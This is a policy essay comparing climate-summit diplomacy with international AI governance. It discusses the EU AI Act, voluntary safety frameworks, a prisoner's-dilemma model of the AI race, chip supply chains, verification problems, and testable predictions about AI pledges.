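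Unlike the declarations, the Act has numbers, dates and a named reviewer, the EU's AI Office. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* describes the office as responsible for enforcing the provisions on general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the threshold of 10²⁵ operations only triggers duties, and a company that fulfils them may train as large a model as it likes. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. The Commission's powers are also only four months old, so it is too soon to say what difference they have made.

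The summits had little influence on the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament added rules for the models behind chatbots in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and five months before the Bletchley summit. In the weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate such models themselves through codes of conduct. All three had just endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which evidently did not commit them to supporting binding rules. They later accepted the compromise law that negotiators settled in December 2023.

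The Seoul commitments more plausibly influenced how the Act works in practice. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter must write a framework with defined levels of risk, much like the ones companies had promised in Seoul. Most of the large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The drafters could build on a dozen existing frameworks, which probably made the requirement easier to write and made it harder for companies to argue that they couldn't meet it.

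A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that wrote a framework voluntarily in 2025 can now face a penalty for breaking it. Legislators had put a similar requirement into a bill in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, but the governor vetoed it. The idea came from the companies' own early policies at least as much as from the summit.

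China's binding rules also predate the Bletchley Declaration. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, mainly to control the chatbots' output. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden ordered developers in the United States to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The United States had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which stayed in place but did not prevent the revocation.

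## What the climate record predicts for AI declarations

People who use the climate summits to predict what AI declarations will achieve usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Since 1992, climate pledges without penalties have mostly led governments to do little more than they would have done anyway.
2. The main reason is that a country bears the full cost of its own restraint but receives only part of the benefit.
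3. Governments and companies racing to build frontier AI have the same incentive, and their declarations carry no penalties either.
4. AI declarations will therefore do little to restrain them.

The claim about past pledges is roughly right, although most signatories kept the Glasgow finance pledge and courts gave some climate pledges legal force. Aklin and Mildenberger would dispute the explanation, because they think domestic industries block climate policy more than fear of free riders does. Their explanation wouldn't improve the prospects for AI declarations, since AI companies are powerful at home too. Most of the disagreement is over whether the AI race resembles the climate problem.

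The choice of precedent also matters. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, calls the Montreal Protocol on ozone arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history and describes the climate crisis as "a stark warning".

### What different writers conclude from the climate summits

In *After Paris*, written days after the Paris AI summit, the AI policy analyst Jared Perlo (2025) urged governments to skip the voluntary stage and hold serious talks on binding limits at the next summit. He noted that it took 21 years of COPs to produce the Paris Agreement, whose emissions targets aren't binding. He argued that uncertainty about the risks of AI was no excuse, because governments at COP1 declared their existing climate efforts inadequate years before scientists reached a strong consensus. Governments could at least draft a text for later use,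 he wrote.

All 36 countries that took part in Kyoto fully complied with their targets, although Perlo says many missed them. Kyoto's larger problem was that the United States never joined, so a binding AI treaty might have more trouble getting countries to join than getting them to comply. The next AI summit, in New Delhi, produced another voluntary text.

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, sees the Paris Agreement as a model for AI. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she proposes combining the agreement's voluntary, regularly updated commitments with the verification used in nuclear agreements. Her plan includes common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and independent testing of dangerous systems. It also includes political bodies that could impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

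The Paris negotiators deliberately left out such consequences, which helped to attract nearly every country. The agreement's wide membership is therefore weak evidence that governments would join Palacio's version. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* proposes a milder mix of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, with help for developing countries. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that peer accountability is weakened when governments avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

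Other writers would start with a framework treaty. Tamminen (2026), in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*, draws on climate change to argue for one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the UNFCCC as a well-known example of such a treaty and describes one proposal for a framework convention on AI with nine possible protocols. Judging by the ozone and climate treaties, the design probably matters less than what states are willing to put in the protocols.

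Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, doubt that better summits or clearer principles will be enough by themselves. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that the United States has no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential models and training methods. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety. But crises also produce bad rules or none, and the researchers found that governments responded best when they could use existing institutions and expertise. They therefore advise governments to write treaty texts and agree on red lines in advance.

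Wilkinson and colleagues accept that even weak UN texts can signal a willingness to talk and make later cooperation easier. Such texts could also serve as drafts after a crisis. The discovery of severe ozone loss two months after the Vienna Convention fits their theory well. Climate change fits less well, because decades of floods and heatwaves have not produced a binding limit on fossil fuels. A crisis may change policy only if it has an obvious cause and an affordable remedy.

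### The argument that the AI race is harder

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that cooperation on climate should get easier with time, while cooperation on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, may not. The essay ranks each outcome for a country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
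|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **You race** | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the essay's account, climate change starts out the same way, but as damage builds up, a stable climate becomes worth more than anything a country could gain by polluting alone. Joint restraint then ranks above polluting alone (4 versus 3), so a country that trusts the others to hold back should do the same. AGI lacks the conditions for this change. A lead in AI is not depleted by overuse, as a fishery is, the first country to succeed might end the contest, and rivals can't easily see each other's progress or safety failures.

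The climate record only partly supports this contrast. The carbon budget for 1.5°C is nearly gone, yet governments plan to produce more fossil fuel than they planned two years earlier. Visible damage has not changed their incentives much, and cheap solar panels have changed them more. According to the essay, the idea that a single round will decide the AI race comes from the most pessimistic models of it. So far companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which gives them some chance to respond to each other's behaviour.

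The essay also argues that racing alone ranks highest only if the winner can control what it builds. If both sides came to believe that a rushed system would probably escape its makers' control, they would rank racing alone closer to 1 than to 4. These rankings depend only on beliefs, so convincing evidence of danger could change the game without a treaty.

### Few developers, but a very fast race

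AI has far fewer decisive actors than climate, which makes agreement easier. About 20 countries produce 80% of the world's fossil fuel, while the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Perlo doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much to AI as they do to emissions.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large models, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines for printing their finest circuits. Coal lies under dozens of countries, so in this respect AI looks more like CFCs, which a few chemical companies made. A few governments could enforce a limit on AI by controlling sales of the chips and the machines.

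That advantage may shrink, because the United States uses chip controls to stay ahead of China, which gives China a strong reason to build its own supply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes AI as involving more diverse actors than climate. This is compatible with Perlo's point, because few companies can train a frontier model, but many people can copy and adapt one after its developer publishes it.

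The speed of AI development mostly makes agreement harder. Countries submit climate plans under the Paris Agreement every five years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and notes that one developer built a frontier data centre in around four months. Suppose governments capped training computation at the start of a five-year cycle, and the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. By the end of the cycle, a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would have needed about 180 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to revise the cap several times a year to keep its effect constant.

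The speed of the AI race has one advantage for pledges. A minister who promises net-zero emissions by 2050 leaves most of the work to successors, but a promise about next year's models has to be met while the same people are in office. The first four AI summits were six to twelve months apart, so governments already meet often enough to review such short-term promises.

### Measurement, substitutes and mistakes

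An AI agreement would be easier to verify if it covered computing capacity than if it covered how dangerous models are. Inspectors could estimate a data centre's capacity from its chips and electricity use, much as researchers calculate CO2 from fuel sales. Nobody has a comparable measure of a model's danger, and the best tests need the developer's cooperation. Methane posed a roughly similar problem before satellites could find leaks. Wilkinson and colleagues say that most AI regulators rely on what companies report or voluntarily let them see. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for two years, which they say is less than the large laboratories spend in a week.

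The lack of a cheap substitute for frontier models is a strong reason to doubt that AI companies will hold back. Grey and Segerie attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, available alternatives to CFCs and financial help for poorer countries. A company that gives up training a frontier model has no equivalent product to sell. Falling costs also make restraint harder in AI. Cheaper solar panels replaced some coal, but cheaper computation lets developers train more powerful models.

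AI companies can reduce some risks without giving up most of their product. A filter that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon lets a company keep selling everything else, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI adopted such safeguards with little outside pressure. Better safety research could let companies limit other risks with as little lost revenue.

The most damaging difference between the climate and AI cases is probably the perceived gain from being first. An oil exporter that ignores a pledge earns extra money but does not expect to get permanently ahead of every rival. Some American and Chinese leaders think AI might give their country a permanent lead, along with a military advantage, and they will act on that belief while they hold it, even if it is wrong.

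Some mistakes in AI are harder to undo than others. CO2 warms the planet for centuries, but no single power station determines the outcome. A developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot recall the copies, and Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an accident that destroyed it. This is a strong reason to set limits early. It also weakens the hope that pledges will gradually turn into laws, or that a first crisis will prompt action, because there may not be decades to wait and a first crisis might not leave anyone able to respond.

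A pause, however, is easy to reverse. A company can restart a training run within days, while a government that closes a coal mine may never reopen it. A company would therefore lose fairly little by pausing for a few months if its rivals did the same.

### Which courts could enforce an AI pledge?

The states that matter most to frontier AI are no easier to sue over AI than they were over climate. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, won't soon change that. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed it but it was still not in force in March 2026. The United States signed but has not ratified it, and China stayed out. Critics quoted by Harvard International Review also object to its exceptions for private companies and military uses.

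Courts and regulators can reach AI companies more easily than they can reach states. The EU cannot fine the United States for its emissions, but it can fine an American developer that sells a model in Europe, and California can penalise a company for breaching its own safety framework. Courts are therefore more likely to enforce AI pledges made by companies than those made by states. Neither kind of pledge yet contains an agreed numerical target like the 25% emissions cut that Dutch judges imposed.

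### The chip game with a substitute and a lead

Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game can illustrate how two of these differences change the incentive to show restraint. Once a group had given 50 chips, giving another red chip cost a player €1 and returned €0.45 to each of the five players. In this illustration, one chip represents a unit of restraint, such as a month's delay for safety tests.

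Call the cost of restraint *c* and the value of the lead that a player loses by holding back alone *L*. The results for each player are then

restraint alone: 0.45 − c − L

restraint by all five: 5 × 0.45 − c.

The lead drops out when everyone holds back, because nobody falls behind. The table uses invented values for the substitute and the lead.

| Version | Cost (c) | Lost lead (L) | Result if one player gives alone | Result for each if all five give |
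|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | €1.00 | €0 | −€0.55 | +€1.25 |
| With a cheap substitute | €0.40 | €0 | +€0.05 | +€1.85 |
| With a lead at stake | €1.00 | €2.00 | −€2.55 | +€1.25 |

If a substitute cuts the cost of restraint below €0.45, restraint is profitable without a declaration. This is roughly what happened when solar farms became cheaper than coal plants.

Review achieves less if restraint also means giving up a lead. Suppose a bad grade feels like losing €1. In the original game, that would persuade a selfish student to give the chip, because giving costs a net €0.55. If giving also loses the lead, it costs €2.55, and the student would rather take the bad grade. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to obey even a binding limit on AI, unless they can shut down one another's data centres. A valuable lead could easily outweigh concern for reputation.

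Joint restraint is still worth €1.25 to each player, so both can still gain from an agreement during a race. But the race makes cheating more dangerous for those who comply, which makes verification more valuable. This is a good argument for the inspectors in Palacio's plan, who matter more in AI than they would under the Paris Agreement. The calculation doesn't account for the American lead, however. An equal pause would preserve that lead, and China might see the lost chance to catch up as a disadvantage.

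A deal between only two players would fail in the original game, because each would spend €1 and get back €0.90. That result depends on how much they fear the catastrophe, which cost each player €20. If it cost each more than €22.50, both would gain from a deal, and above €47.50 each would hold back even without one.

A small group therefore needs a strong shared belief in the danger. Finke explicitly assumes that governments will fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear helped them accept international inspections. The New Delhi declaration never mentions risk and gives little sign of such fear.

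### If a bad review costs nothing, it will raise ambition more than it changes conduct

In the chip experiment, grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. The Paris deadline likewise produced many emissions targets, but the later review did not visibly raise the largest emitters' pledges.

AI companies have followed a similar pattern so far. Several published their first safety frameworks in the month of the Seoul deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened promises that would have held them back while competitors continued, as one would expect when slowing down means losing a lead.

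AI could turn out differently because a developer's customers and employees can leave after a bad evaluation, while a government doesn't lose customers over a weak climate plan. The prediction would be wrong if two or more leading developers each held back a finished model for several months because outside testers found it unsafe, without being legally ordered to and even though a rival was selling a comparable model.

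### If a pledge covers something a government controls, the government will usually keep it

The Glasgow pledges on finance and methane support this prediction. Ministers could tell a few public lenders to stop financing fossil fuels, but they had much less control over the thousands of wells and farms that emit methane.

The closest AI example is a very recent agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that military AI decisions should involve humans. They reached it in Shenzhen in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each president commands his own armed forces, so both can carry it out. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement in one sentence as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could differ greatly. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi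 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

The prediction could fail because of secrecy. Campaigners found breaches of the finance pledge in annual reports and loan records, but nobody outside the armed forces can inspect a command system. Both countries might also keep the AI pledge for years without giving up anything they wanted, since few generals want a machine to start a war on its own.

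A second agreement will be easier to check. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments agreed in September to create a way to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they were due to meet for a related dialogue by November. The prediction would look wrong if officials left the channel unused during a serious incident, or if either country let an AI system launch a major attack by itself.

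Such modest steps may not build the trust for larger ones that their supporters often hope for. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that groups who started with an easier form of cooperation did not trust one another more afterwards. Pledge and review did not raise cooperation either, though the researchers thought it could act as a safeguard. Real diplomats meet far more often than laboratory volunteers, so the result is only a warning against assuming that a military pledge will lead to limits on training.

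### If signing costs nothing, signatories will keep building

The United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Brazil and Australia all approved oil or gas projects around the time they led climate summits. In the week of the Shenzhen agreement, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. The agreement has no provision for either country to build less, which gives his claim some support.

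AI allows a comparison between signatories and non-signatories that climate researchers never had, because nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call of November 2026, but Google and Meta did not. It would count against the prediction if the signatories' training computation grew clearly more slowly than the others' over the next two years, and shortages of money, chips or electricity did not explain the difference. Even then, the signatories might have grown more slowly because they were already more cautious, which could also have made them readier to sign.

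The prediction could also fail because there are so few companies that a handful of chief executives could agree to slow most frontier AI development. Competition law might stop them unless governments took part or gave permission.

### If every country has to agree, the text will contain no real limit

The need for consensus kept fossil fuels out of COP decisions for almost thirty years and then led to the vague wording adopted in Dubai. AI declarations likewise lost most of their safety content as more countries signed, though the hosts' priorities also contributed. Few governments joined the more detailed Paris Call, and neither the United States nor China did.

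Per Capita's *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* (2025) compares the United States' absence from the climate accord with its absence from the AI declaration. It calls the United States the world's largest emitter, but China emits more than twice as much CO2. The United States leads in AI, however, so an AI agreement without it would miss a larger share of the problem than a climate agreement without it does.

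The United States and China matter most, and they could agree on a real limit without persuading 190 other countries, so the prediction's gloomier implication may not hold. They have begun to talk, although Wu reports no major breakthroughs from their September summit. A global declaration with a numerical limit and a named inspector would refute the prediction. A similar agreement between only these two countries would not refute it, but would make the weakness of global declarations much less important.

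### If a binding law can use a pledge, specific wording will matter years later

The judges in the Urgenda case could rely on binding human-rights law and a specific figure from texts that governments had repeatedly endorsed. The order to Shell was overturned on appeal because the court had no such figure.

AI already has a weak version of this in the EU's code of practice, which calls for safety frameworks much like those companies promised in Seoul. Regulators would probably have asked for something similar anyway, so the Seoul text may only have saved them time. The thresholds ministers discussed in Seoul could have had a larger effect, but the ministers never finished them.

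The speed of AI development is the main threat to this prediction. The Urgenda case took more than seven years from the first letter to the final judgment, and a threshold written for today's models could be useless by the time a court applied it. Regulators can act faster than courts, and a threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on computation. The prediction would be wrong if governments agreed on specific thresholds and, five years later, no court or regulator had used them to decide what a developer must do.
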